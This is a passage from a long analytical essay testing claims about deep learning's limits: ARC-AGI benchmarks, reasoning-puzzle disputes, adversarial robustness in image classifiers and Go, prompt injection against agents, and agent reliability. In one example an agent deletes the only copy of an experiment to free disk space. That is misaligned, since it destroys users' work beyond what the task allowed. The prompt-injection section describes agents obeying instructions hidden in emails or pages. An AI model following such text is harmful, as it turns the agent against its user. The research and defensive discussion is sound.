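The obvious reply is that models already learn from few examples in the context window, and that they need their enormous initial training only once. Amodei has argued along these lines, placing this training somewhere between evolution and a person's own learning. On that view, the teenager's ten hours at the wheel correspond to the examples in a prompt, and the trillions of tokens partly to everything that prepared the teenager to drive.

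This is a good reply for a company that wants to use a trained model, but it doesn't fully answer Sutskever. The teenager's preparation included only about 100 million words, and BabyLM models trained on that much text cannot reliably learn from a prompt. The reply also works best when the initial training covered similar tasks. Tasks unlike any in that training, which the ARC puzzles are meant to provide, would show more about how well a model generalizes.

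### A test for the surviving claim

A model would disprove the claim about training from scratch if it learned from 100 million words and matched 13-year-olds across language tests. No model trained on more text could have written, translated or selected those words. Developers could use any amount of computing and repeat the text any number of times, since the claim is about data. They could also add as much ordinary video as a child sees, if any speech in it counted towards the 100 million words.

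The model and a few hundred 13-year-olds would then answer the same new questions. These should cover rare grammar, reading comprehension, everyday physical events, what a speaker implies, and how to use a word just after hearing its definition. The model would have to reach the 13-year-olds' median score on every part, so that a high grammar score could not make up for guessing about the physical world.

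## Situations unlike the training data

Deep learning models still fall further behind people on things their training barely covered. A trained model may need only a few examples of a task because it has already seen thousands of similar ones. Critics have long made the stronger claim that this is the whole explanation and that deep learning breaks down on really new problems, but that claim has turned out to be false.

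A situation is out of distribution if it differs from the training data in a way that matters to the task. The distribution is how often each kind of example occurs in that data. For a spam filter trained on English messages, a Finnish message is out of distribution, but a new English one is not. Out-of-distribution generalization means performing well in such situations, for example by classifying the Finnish message correctly. A robot in an unfamiliar home faces a similar problem, as does a model given input designed to fool it.

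### Why novelty is hard to test

Marcus could show that his small network failed outside its training data because he had chosen every training example. Nobody outside the company that developed a frontier model can do the same for that model, because the training data is vast and developers keep most of the details secret. Even a complete list of the data wouldn't show whether a puzzle is new to the model, because the puzzle can share its solution with an old one that looks nothing like it.

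This makes the claim hard to disprove, because a critic can say that something similar to any problem a model solves must have been in the training data, and that any problem it fails was truly new. For a fair test, researchers have to define what counts as new before they run the model.

### Chollet's definition and his puzzles

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, proposed such a test in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it picks up new skills across a range of tasks, given its priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience (what it learns from afterwards) and how much generalization the tasks require. Under this definition, skill alone says little about intelligence, because a system can reach almost any level of skill with enough practice. If a program needs millions of games to play chess as well as a person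 who has played a few thousand, and both started with similar knowledge, the person is more intelligent.

The test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and one rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) includes the example of removing everything except the largest structure. The pairs for that rule might show several shapes on the left and only the biggest on the right. The solver then gets a grid with different shapes and must produce the answer cell by cell. The puzzles rely on things small children know, such as that objects persist and can be inside one another, so wide reading should not help.

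People find the ARC puzzles easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. Computers did much worse. The winner of a 2020 competition with 913 teams solved about 20% by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models larger hardly helped. GPT-3 scored 0%, and GPT-4.5 reached only about 10%, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*. Chollet concluded that scaling up training had improved memorized skill, not the ability to handle something new.

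Then in December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the computing. Chollet credited it with "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models" (quoted in Willison, 2024). OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, which the rules allow. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also quotes Chollet as saying that the puzzles were "not an acid test for AGI", and points out that they are specialised, since each has a single correct answer and the solver always looks for the simplest rule that fits.

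Chollet also correctly forecast that o3 might score below 30% on a harder version. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with puzzles that take people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds, because several rules interact. According to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, the version of o3 that OpenAI released scored no more than 3% in the settings that testers could complete. But ARC-AGI-2 stayed hard for AI models for little more than a year. The latest scores in the table come from ARC Prize's *Results*, the leaderboard of the foundation that Chollet co-founded to run the tests.

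| Version | Released | Early score | Best score listed in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% (GPT-3) | 98.5% (several models) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3% at most (o3) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 100% (GPT-6.2) |

Chollet has been right throughout about the limits of large-scale pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In 2025, he wrote in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that it had "plateaued on true generalization". The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that models with only this training still did poorly on the 2019 puzzles in March 2026. The gains came from reasoning models, which are also deep learning, so his forecast about pretraining doesn't show that deep learning as a whole has the same limit.

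### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player should have learned in the earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and rejected any level that random play would win more than once in 10,000 attempts. The benchmark tests how a player handles a game it is seeing for the first time, unlike EBR-bench, which measures improvement over repeated play.

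The score depends on how few actions the player needs. For each level it is

(h / a)²

where h is the number of actions a typical successful person took and a is the number the model took. If people need 20 actions and the model takes 40, it gets 25%, and if it takes 100 it gets 4%. Testers stop the run at that point, five times the human figure. Later levels count for more, and a model that beats people can earn a small bonus. Thinking is free, because only moves in the game count as actions.

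The foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, which is a lower standard than it sounds. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that at launch the human baseline h came from the second-best of the ten. By April the foundation was using the median of those who completed the level. Opus 4.6's published score rose from 0.25% to 0.50% between the two versions, so easier marking can explain only a tiny part of the later rise in scores.

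GPT-6 Astra's two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, differ mainly because of memory. In the Standard harness, the model gets a new request for each move. Its visible reply carries over to the next request but its private reasoning doesn't, so it has to write down everything it will need. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the private reasoning between moves and condenses it when the record grows too long. Neither harness gives the model any advice about the games.

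Results at different reasoning settings support this explanation. With the Standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With the adapter, it never fell below 96.7%, even with reasoning set to "none". The adapter runs were also cheaper at every setting. Astra could evidently work out the games, but it often lost track of what it had worked out.

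The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes the press, itself included, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the Standard harness. The fair measure of progress is 62.7% against 7.8%. But 99.9% is the better figure for judging the claim that AI can't handle unfamiliar problems, because the human players could also remember what they had been thinking.

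With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than models even after models could finish the games. By mid-November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had scored 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 97.72%, though the leaderboard includes results from both harnesses without labelling which one was used.

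### Did the developers train for the test?

Private puzzles protect against memorized answers, but a developer can still train on millions of similar ones. A model generates puzzles in the same style and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the model trains on the correct ones. After enough of this training, few of the private puzzles differ much from those the model has already seen.

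ARC Prize (2025) believes that something like this happened, intentionally or not, with the first two versions. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 used "green" for the number 3 and "magenta" for 6. ARC uses the same colours for those numbers, but the testers had given the model only numbers and had not mentioned ARC. This is good evidence that Gemini 3 was trained on ARC material, but ARC Prize says it doesn't know how much the training helped.

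Cognizant trained a network with 75 million weights, tiny by current standards, on nothing but ARC data. Training and testing together took about four hours on one chip. The network solved roughly 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles, about the same as o3's score on the semi-private ones, but only 17% on ARC-AGI-2. These are the company's own figures, but they illustrate Chollet's point that skill can come from practice, and they show that a high score on ARC-AGI-1 doesn't require general intelligence.

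Scores on the leaderboard show a similar pattern. Inkling 2 Small, which the company Thinking Machines released in November, scored 96.5% on the first version and 81.7% on the second, but 2.55% on the third. The score of a model that could handle unfamiliar problems in general should not fall that far when the format changes. Poor note-taking may explain some of the drop, as it did for Astra.

Training for ARC-AGI-3 is harder, because 110 of its games are private and the designers gave them different mechanics from the public ones. Before the launch, the foundation paid researchers to build scaffolds after seeing just three games. One scaffold raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. Such narrow preparation could not produce 99.9% across 55 unseen games. Training on thousands of invented games with hidden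 rules might, but no outsider can check whether OpenAI did this.

A model that has practised on thousands of games and can then work out a new one faster than people do has still learned the fairly general skill of finding hidden rules by experiment. It is unclear whether that skill works outside small, tidy games. Under Chollet's definition, the practice should also count against the model's intelligence, but the action score doesn't account for it.

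In April Chollet said that rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. That improvement came within six months. In a verdict that Chollet reviewed before publication, his foundation called Astra meaningful progress towards generalization but not AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals while the real world is complex and open-ended. This fits the standard he set in December 2024, that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Success on one benchmark cannot show that AI meets this standard, since a single other task of that kind would show that it does not.

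The foundation has not settled on a successor. In September it said it was exploring how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* already refers to ARC-AGI-4 as a test of open-ended innovation. Few ordinary people could pass a demanding test of either ability, so such a test would differ from puzzles that anyone can do.

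### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), from Apple, is the best-known criticism of reasoning models. It tested them on four puzzles whose difficulty could be raised step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also there.

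Shojaee and colleagues tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, with 25 attempts at each size of puzzle. Every model did well on puzzles up to a certain size and solved almost none beyond it. Near that size, the models also began to use fewer tokens for reasoning, although they had plenty left. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi made no difference. The researchers concluded that the models lacked general problem-solving ability.

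Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he says Claude mostly wrote. He pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat for three, so the team had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. He also argued that long answers ran into output limits. At about ten tokens per move, a Tower of Hanoi solution for 13 disks needs about 82,000 tokens, but the limit for Claude and R1 was 64,000. When he asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models usually wrote a correct one.

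Lawsen's point about River Crossing is decisive for the larger puzzles. His point about output limits is weaker, as he partly concedes. Most models collapsed before nine disks, and eight disks need only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. He suggests that the models cut their answers short, and some answers did include a note that the rest would be left out. His own experiment was also small, and the Hanoi program is in many textbooks, so models can write it mostly from recall.

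A retest later that summer, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), partly supported both sides. Models still struggled at around eight disks even when they could work in short stages, so output length was not the only problem. But they easily solved River Crossing with more than 100 pairs when given only solvable versions. Solvable versions of that size need a boat that holds at least four people, which allows a simple repeating pattern.

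Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but not River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11. Neither objection applies to this result, and it is the most useful one for the question of novelty. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. That would explain why the shorter puzzle was harder, though River Crossing also has more possible wrong moves at each step. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and an agent with a code interpreter can now solve such puzzles by running a search. The collapse is therefore no longer a limit on AI systems, though it may still affect a network that has to write out every move without tools.

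### Old problems with new details

Another way to separate reasoning from recall is to change a problem the model has probably seen. In 2024, researchers at Apple turned 100 school arithmetic problems into templates and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most models scored lower on the new versions, but the strongest models' scores barely changed. In a separate part of the study, adding an irrelevant clause to the problems caused much larger drops.

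In 2025, Kaixuan Huang and colleagues altered 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a public collection of competition questions, in two ways. Simple changes left the original solution method intact, while hard changes looked just as small but made that method fail. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16% lower on the problems with hard changes, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking about 13% lower. Some models still applied the original method to problems where it no longer worked.

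Part of that drop may reflect harder mathematics, since problems that the standard method can't solve often need a more advanced one. People are also prone to this mistake, and the study had no human group for comparison. The tested models are at least two generations old. Their successors have proved new theorems, so a percentage measured in 2025 is weak evidence about them, but the study's design is still good.

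The cleanest experiment would be to train two frontier models, leave one field out of the second model's training data, and compare how well each learns that field from a textbook. A single training run costs about $500 million, so developers have little reason to pay for this. The nearest substitute is to test models on a game that didn't exist when they were trained. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called FLUX. Language models given the rules in ordinary language won about 11% of their games. They made illegal moves, lost track of the state of play and planned only a step or two ahead. Small agents trained in a simulator of the game won about 79%.

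This comparison is uneven because the agents had practised the game and received its exact state, while the language models had to follow it through text. It shows the value of practice and a reliable record more than any inability to deal with new rules. The researchers turned the written rules into a simulator, which a current agent might do for itself. When ARC Prize gave Astra a code interpreter for ARC-AGI-3, Astra wrote a program to navigate a maze game, then added others for fighting and for predicting the guards' patrols.

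### Reading a clock

Models still struggle with some tasks long after solving puzzles designed to defeat them. Alek Safar published ClockBench in September 2025 with clock faces he had designed, and the best model read 13.3% of them correctly. The top score had risen to 50.1% by the AI Index of spring 2026, compared with 90.1% for people. The Decoder presents this as an example of AI's "jagged frontier", because the same index reports that Gemini Deep Think won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

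Poor coverage in the training data is a plausible reason for the errors. The web has plenty of pictures of clocks, but few captions give the time, and watch advertisements nearly always show about ten past ten. Perception matters too, because a model has to judge the angles of two thin hands. The score of 50.1% predates GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4.

Clocks are also a poor test of the general claim. A developer could have a program draw a million clocks and label each with the right time. A model trained on them would read clocks well but be no better at reading an unfamiliar gauge.

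### From "cannot" to "much weaker"

The claim that deep learning cannot solve novel problems no longer holds for problems with fixed rules and a definite goal, unless "novel" is defined as whatever models still fail at. In December 2025, ARC Prize proposed instead that a model's reasoning is tied to its knowledge. On this view, reasoning models can reliably take over a type of work if their training covered the field well and a program can check the results, but they are much weaker elsewhere.

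People also reason better about familiar material, although the foundation finds this strange in models because it thinks human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in the same way. In the psychologist Peter Wason's card task, the player must decide which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. Richard Griggs and James Cox found in 1982 that about three-quarters of students succeeded when the rule was that beer drinkers must be over 19, but none did when the same problem used letters and numbers. Any loss of ability in models on unfamiliar material should therefore be compared with the loss in people.

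Inkling 2 Small's collapse on ARC-AGI-3, models' trouble with River Crossing and the clock scores all suggest that models still struggle in situations unlike their training data. But these results come from a smaller model or from older ones, and only the clock scores have a good human comparison. The leading models of late 2026 have beaten people on the best public test of unfamiliar rules. The narrower claim therefore still holds, but the evidence for it is weaker than its supporters usually admit.

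### A test with a hundred new domains

Overturning this claim would take a test that measures how much worse both people and models do when the rules are unfamiliar. Independent teams would build a hundred pairs of tasks. One task in each pair would be familiar, such as solving a chess ending, answering a question of traffic law or reading a clock. The other would have the same logical structure but use rules invented for the test, as in a board game with new pieces, an imaginary country's traffic code or a dial with a made-up scale. No more than ten pairs should involve grids or video games, because developers may have trained models heavily on those.

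Developers would have to freeze their models before the teams began work. The organisers would register the tasks, the scaffold and the scoring with an outside body before the first run, and would never use an invented domain again. The same people would attempt both halves of each pair, with the same explanations as the model. The familiar tasks should be hard enough that the model gets some wrong, since a perfect score could hide part of its advantage there. The result for each pair is

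extra loss = (model's familiar score − model's new score) − (people's familiar score − people's new score)

If a model falls from 90% to 75% and people fall from 80% to 70%, the extra loss is 5 points. An average extra loss below 5 points, with 95% confidence, would overturn the claim. If the extra loss has a standard deviation of 15 points across pairs, the average of a hundred pairs has a standard error of 1.5 points, so a model would pass this test with a measured average of about 2.5 points or less. A model that lost no more than people would pass 95% of the time, and one with a true extra loss of 5 points would pass 5% of the time.

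## Inputs chosen to cause errors

An adversarial input is one that someone has chosen to make a system err, unlike a clock with an unusual face, which confuses a model by accident. Marcus's complaint that nobody has a robust defence against adversarial inputs still holds for image classifiers, which researchers have tried to protect since 2013, and for the agents that companies now sell.

Average-case performance is how often a system is right on the inputs it usually gets. Worst-case performance is how well it does on the most damaging input anyone could give it. A system can be excellent on average and still fail badly in the worst case. Suppose a spam filter misjudges one message in a million. An office that receives 1,000 messages a day would see an error about every three years, but an attacker who finds a message that gets through can send it every day. Ordinary tests seldom reveal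 such an error, because a random sample is unlikely to include it. Ordinary training is also likely to miss it, because training only reduces errors on the examples provided.

### Training against the worst case

The standard test for image classifiers uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, for a total of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. An adversarial example is an image that the classifier gets wrong after a change so slight that a person would still see the same thing. Usually, no number may change by more than 8, about 3% of the range.

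Adversarial training tries to prepare a network for such changes. It looks for the weights θ that achieve

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, δ is the change to the image, ε is the largest change allowed to any one number in the image, and L measures the network's error. The inner part finds the allowed change to each image that makes the error largest. The outer part chooses the weights that minimize the average of this largest error over all images (E). Ordinary training is the special case in which δ is always zero.

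Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the training program searches for a damaging change and the network learns to resist what the search finds. Testers also rely on a search, so a network's measured accuracy under attack may be too high, because a better search could find more errors. Certification calculates a limit that the error cannot exceed under any allowed change, which proves that the network is right on some images. This limit can be higher than the largest possible error, so certified accuracy may be too low, and the true accuracy lies between the certified and measured values.

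### From 0% to 74%

Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that invisible changes to images could make leading image classifiers fail, and that the same altered images often caused errors in other networks. *Position* (2025) describes the following years as a cycle in which researchers proposed defences, others broke them, and new defences appeared. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recent defences and broke six completely and a seventh in part.

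Adversarial training, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues put into its modern form, has lasted much better. The table shows the best CIFAR-10 results of selected years on RobustBench, as of April 2026. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that runs the same strong attacks on every entry. Clean accuracy is measured on unaltered images, and robust accuracy on images under attack.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
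|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best of 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Best of 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best of 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Best of 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Robust accuracy rose by nearly 22 points between 2018 and 2020 but by only 8 in the next four years. Nobody had beaten the 2024 result by April 2026. Fewer people may be trying, since much of the research has moved to language models. The best network still fails under attack on more than a fifth of the images it normally gets right.

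Some of these scores could also fall. One entry's score fell from 71.28% on the standard attacks to 64.20% when testers added others. New attacks can't lower a certified score, but certified scores are much lower to begin with. The one network that RobustBench lists as verifiable, from 2020, has a proven accuracy of 32.24% and scores 32.64% under attack, so its true accuracy against attacks lies between the two. Its accuracy on unaltered inputs is only 44.73%. Bohang Zhang and colleagues raised the proven figure to 40.06% in 2022 with a different network design.

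### Why small changes have large effects

One explanation, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014, is that an image contains so many numbers that tiny changes to them can add up. A very simple classifier might add up 3,072 numbers, giving each a weight of +1 or −1. If every number changes by 8 in a random direction, most of the changes cancel out and the total typically moves by about 440. If every change pushes the total the same way, it moves by 24,576, about 55 times as much. This is why a network can ignore random noise yet fail on a chosen change of the same size. But human eyes also take in many signals, so the number of inputs can't be the whole explanation.

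Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that networks rely on patterns that are useful but fragile. They altered training images slightly so that one network mistook them for other classes, then labelled the images with those wrong classes. Nearly every label looked wrong to a person. Yet a new network trained only on these images classified 63% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. The alterations must have contained real information about the classes, in patterns that people cannot see and that small changes can reverse.

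If that is right, a robust network has to give up some useful information. *VanillaBench* (2026) finds that robust networks are still less accurate than ordinary networks on unaltered images, especially on harder tests, though the gap has narrowed.

The third explanation is a shortage of data. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues showed in 2018 that, in a simple statistical model, learning to resist attacks can take far more examples than learning to classify. RobustBench's results fit this well. One method from 2024 scored 57.09% with the standard training images and 67.73% with 20 million synthetic images added, even though the second network was slightly smaller. The leading entry used 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the size of the original training set. All three explanations could be true at once, since a network may need more data to learn which patterns are fragile.

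### The Go program that loses to a weak player

Go seems ideal for building a robust system, because programs are far better than people at it, the attacker can only make legal moves, and self-play gives a program constant practice against an opponent playing to win. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested the robustness of KataGo, the strongest program available to the public. They trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

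A program that human amateurs can beat won more than 97% of its games against the Go program KataGo, which was playing at superhuman strength. It steered games towards positions where KataGo's stones formed a large ring, which KataGo treated as safe until it was too late to save. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, it lost 72% of games. The same strategy worked against other superhuman Go programs, and human experts learned to use it.

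*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) studied three ways to remove the weakness. KataGo's developer had already added ring positions to its training, and the improved versions resisted the original attacker. But the researchers trained new attackers against them. *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary, reports that one won only 27% of games when the December 2023 version examined 65,536 positions per move. A later attacker won 56% at the same setting against the stronger version of May 2024. Another won 91% at 512 positions by exploiting a completely different mistake.

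Next, the team trained an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds. The final defender could beat all the earlier attackers, but the ninth attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 positions. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing, won 81% at 512 positions but only 4% at 4,096. The team also rebuilt the program around a transformer to test whether KataGo's network design caused the weakness. That version lost 78% of games to an attacker trained against it.

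Tseng and colleagues found that most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. A novice can learn to defend against it from a short explanation, whereas the programs learned to handle particular rings and failed on slightly different ones. Fragile but useful patterns also explain these failures poorly, because a Go program can resist unusual opponents without playing worse against normal ones. The team still hopes that training on a much wider variety of attacks could work, since defending against any fixed attack took little compute. It tested only programs from May 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

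### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

An agent built on a language model reads emails, web pages and files written by strangers. This text may contain hidden instructions, which the agent may follow instead of its user's. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It is more dangerous than a misread photograph because an agent can send messages, move files and spend money.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that developers can ever fully solve prompt injection. His article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025, compares it to a similar weakness in databases, which once ran attackers' data as commands. Programmers fixed that weakness by keeping commands and data strictly apart. A language model has no such division, because it predicts the next token from everything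 in its context window. OpenAI also conceded that month that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

Failure rates have nevertheless fallen a long way. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in late 2025 a single strong attack succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time, rising to 63% within 100 attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives results from the Opus 5 system card, the safety report Anthropic published with the model in July. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 0.2% of the time on the first attempt and 2.0% within 15. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from any other company, and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

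Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it includes. However, Opus 5.5 refused openly malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives failure rates, which it attributes to OpenAI, of 0.01% on direct attacks and 2.87% on attacks that arrive in outside material. All these figures predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and the two companies' tests differ too much to rank one company's models against the other's.

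How often attacks succeed depends on the setting as well as the model. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted programming environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 57.1% of the time, even with safeguards on. Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios, but that result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 2.3%. Attackers can also search for a scenario that works instead of choosing one at random.

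Training on known attacks has had much the same problem as in Go. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a study in which researchers trained a small model on either 7,132 successful attacks from one automated tool or 4,282 from another. They then tried new attacks on 40 tasks chosen because the model was weak on them before this training. At worst, the model trained on more attacks failed on 19 tasks and the other on 11. The researchers think the larger collection consisted mostly of the same few attacks in different words. When they rewarded variety, attackers who kept adapting still succeeded on up to 10% of the tasks.

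Defence is difficult mainly because the attacker moves last. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that the strongest defences restricted where an agent could get the details of an action, such as the address for a payment, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. David C likewise recommends ordinary software that limits what an agent can do, and advises against using a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich built such a system in 2025. It completed 77% of a set of office tasks with provable protection, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. But the proof covers only what the agent does with its tools, so a false statement in an email could still end up in the agent's summary.

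### Are people any better?

People fall for optical illusions and fraudulent emails, so perhaps no learner can be fully robust. Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues reported in *Nature Communications* in 2023 that image changes designed to fool networks also influence people. Asked which of two altered photographs looked more like a cat, participants picked the one altered to make a network see a cat slightly more often than chance. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained the network that leads RobustBench, estimated that people too would correctly classify only about 90% of CIFAR-10 images under attack, because some of the altered images no longer clearly show the original object.

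This is a good argument against demanding perfection, but 90% is still well above 73.71%. The effect on people in Veerabadran's study was also only a slight bias in a forced choice, while an ordinary network gives completely wrong answers. The comparison favours people in one respect, because an attacker can test millions of inputs on a copy of a network but not on a person. But this is a real disadvantage for anyone who relies on the network. A successful attack may also work on every copy in use, while a trick that fools one employee may not fool another.

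### A guarantee or a year of attacks

A certified accuracy of 90% on CIFAR-10 under the usual rule, with clean accuracy no lower than an ordinary network's, would overturn the claim that nobody can make an image classifier robust to small changes. That result would not make the network secure in general. *Position* argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, and a guarantee about changes of up to 8 in each number does not cover a rotated image or a sticker on the object.

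Agents face an open-ended range of inputs, so a sustained public challenge would be a better test for them. A developer would place its agent in a realistic but isolated office and let anyone attack it for a year. The developer would give attackers a full description of the defences and offer $1 million for the first success. Independent judges would decide beforehand which actions count as a successful attack, such as sending a confidential file to an outsider. If an attack succeeded, the developer could repair the agent, but the year would start again.

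The agent would also have to complete at least 95% as many legitimate tasks as an unprotected version. Otherwise a developer could win by having it refuse nearly everything. In the study that Help Net Security describes, a filter called PromptGuard blocked slightly more attempts at one type of attack than the researchers' own method did, but the agent using it completed only 16.19% of its users' tasks.

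## Getting it right every time

Even without an attacker, an agent can handle the same request correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday. One claimed limit is that no deep-learning system can do a whole job without someone checking its work and make as few mistakes as a careful employee. This claim still stands because nobody has publicly shown a system that can. A stronger claim, that small errors must pile up until any long task fails, has been overturned.

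### Five meanings of "reliable"

An agent that handles refund requests for an airline can be judged on five measures. Accuracy is the share of requests it gets right. Consistency is how often it reaches the same result when it gets the same request again. Stability under rewording means that "I want my money back" and "Please refund my ticket" lead to the same result. The agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its record, so that it is right 80% of the time when it claims to be 80% sure. Severity is how much harm its mistakes do. For example, refunding the wrong person is more severe than refunding late, because it loses money.

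Agents with the same accuracy can differ in how consistently they succeed on a given task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares two agents that are both 60% accurate. One always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks, while the other succeeds 60% of the time on every task. An airline could give the first agent only the requests it handles well, but the second might fail on any request.

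A good result can also hide a severe mistake. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark still scored the run as solved because the agent finished the build.

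### Once in eight runs, or all eight

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and its chance of succeeding every time is pᵏ. Researchers call the first pass@k and the second passᵏ.

| Success per run | At least one success in eight runs | Eight successes in eight runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
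| 80% | Over 99.99% | 17% |
| 90% | Over 99.99% | 43% |
| 99% | Over 99.99% | 92% |
| 99.9% | Over 99.99% | 99.2% |

The middle column is the relevant one if someone can recognise a good result. For example, a programmer with thorough tests can run an agent eight times and keep a version that passes. An airline issuing refunds should look at the last column, because it can't try several payments and then keep the correct one.

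Because real tasks differ in difficulty, an agent that succeeds in 90% of single runs could succeed in all eight of eight runs on anywhere from 43% to 90% of tasks. The figure is 43% if every run independently has a 90% chance of success, and 90% if the agent always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a customer-service test in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, succeeded in 61% of single runs and in all eight runs on 25% of tasks. If it had had the same chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded in all eight runs on about 2% of them.

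### Do errors compound?

LeCun's formula for tokens, (1 − ε)ⁿ, also gives an agent's chance of completing an n-step task if mistakes are permanent and each step goes wrong with probability ε. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right then completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, and one that gets 99.9% right completes it 90% of the time. Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets an agent take about ten times as many steps with the same chance of success.

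But the errors of real agents are not independent. Rahman's team studied 2,518 runs in software repair, command-line work and biological data analysis. People marked the first mistake in each run, and the software repair and command-line runs also had a label for every step. A wrong step made the next step 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong.

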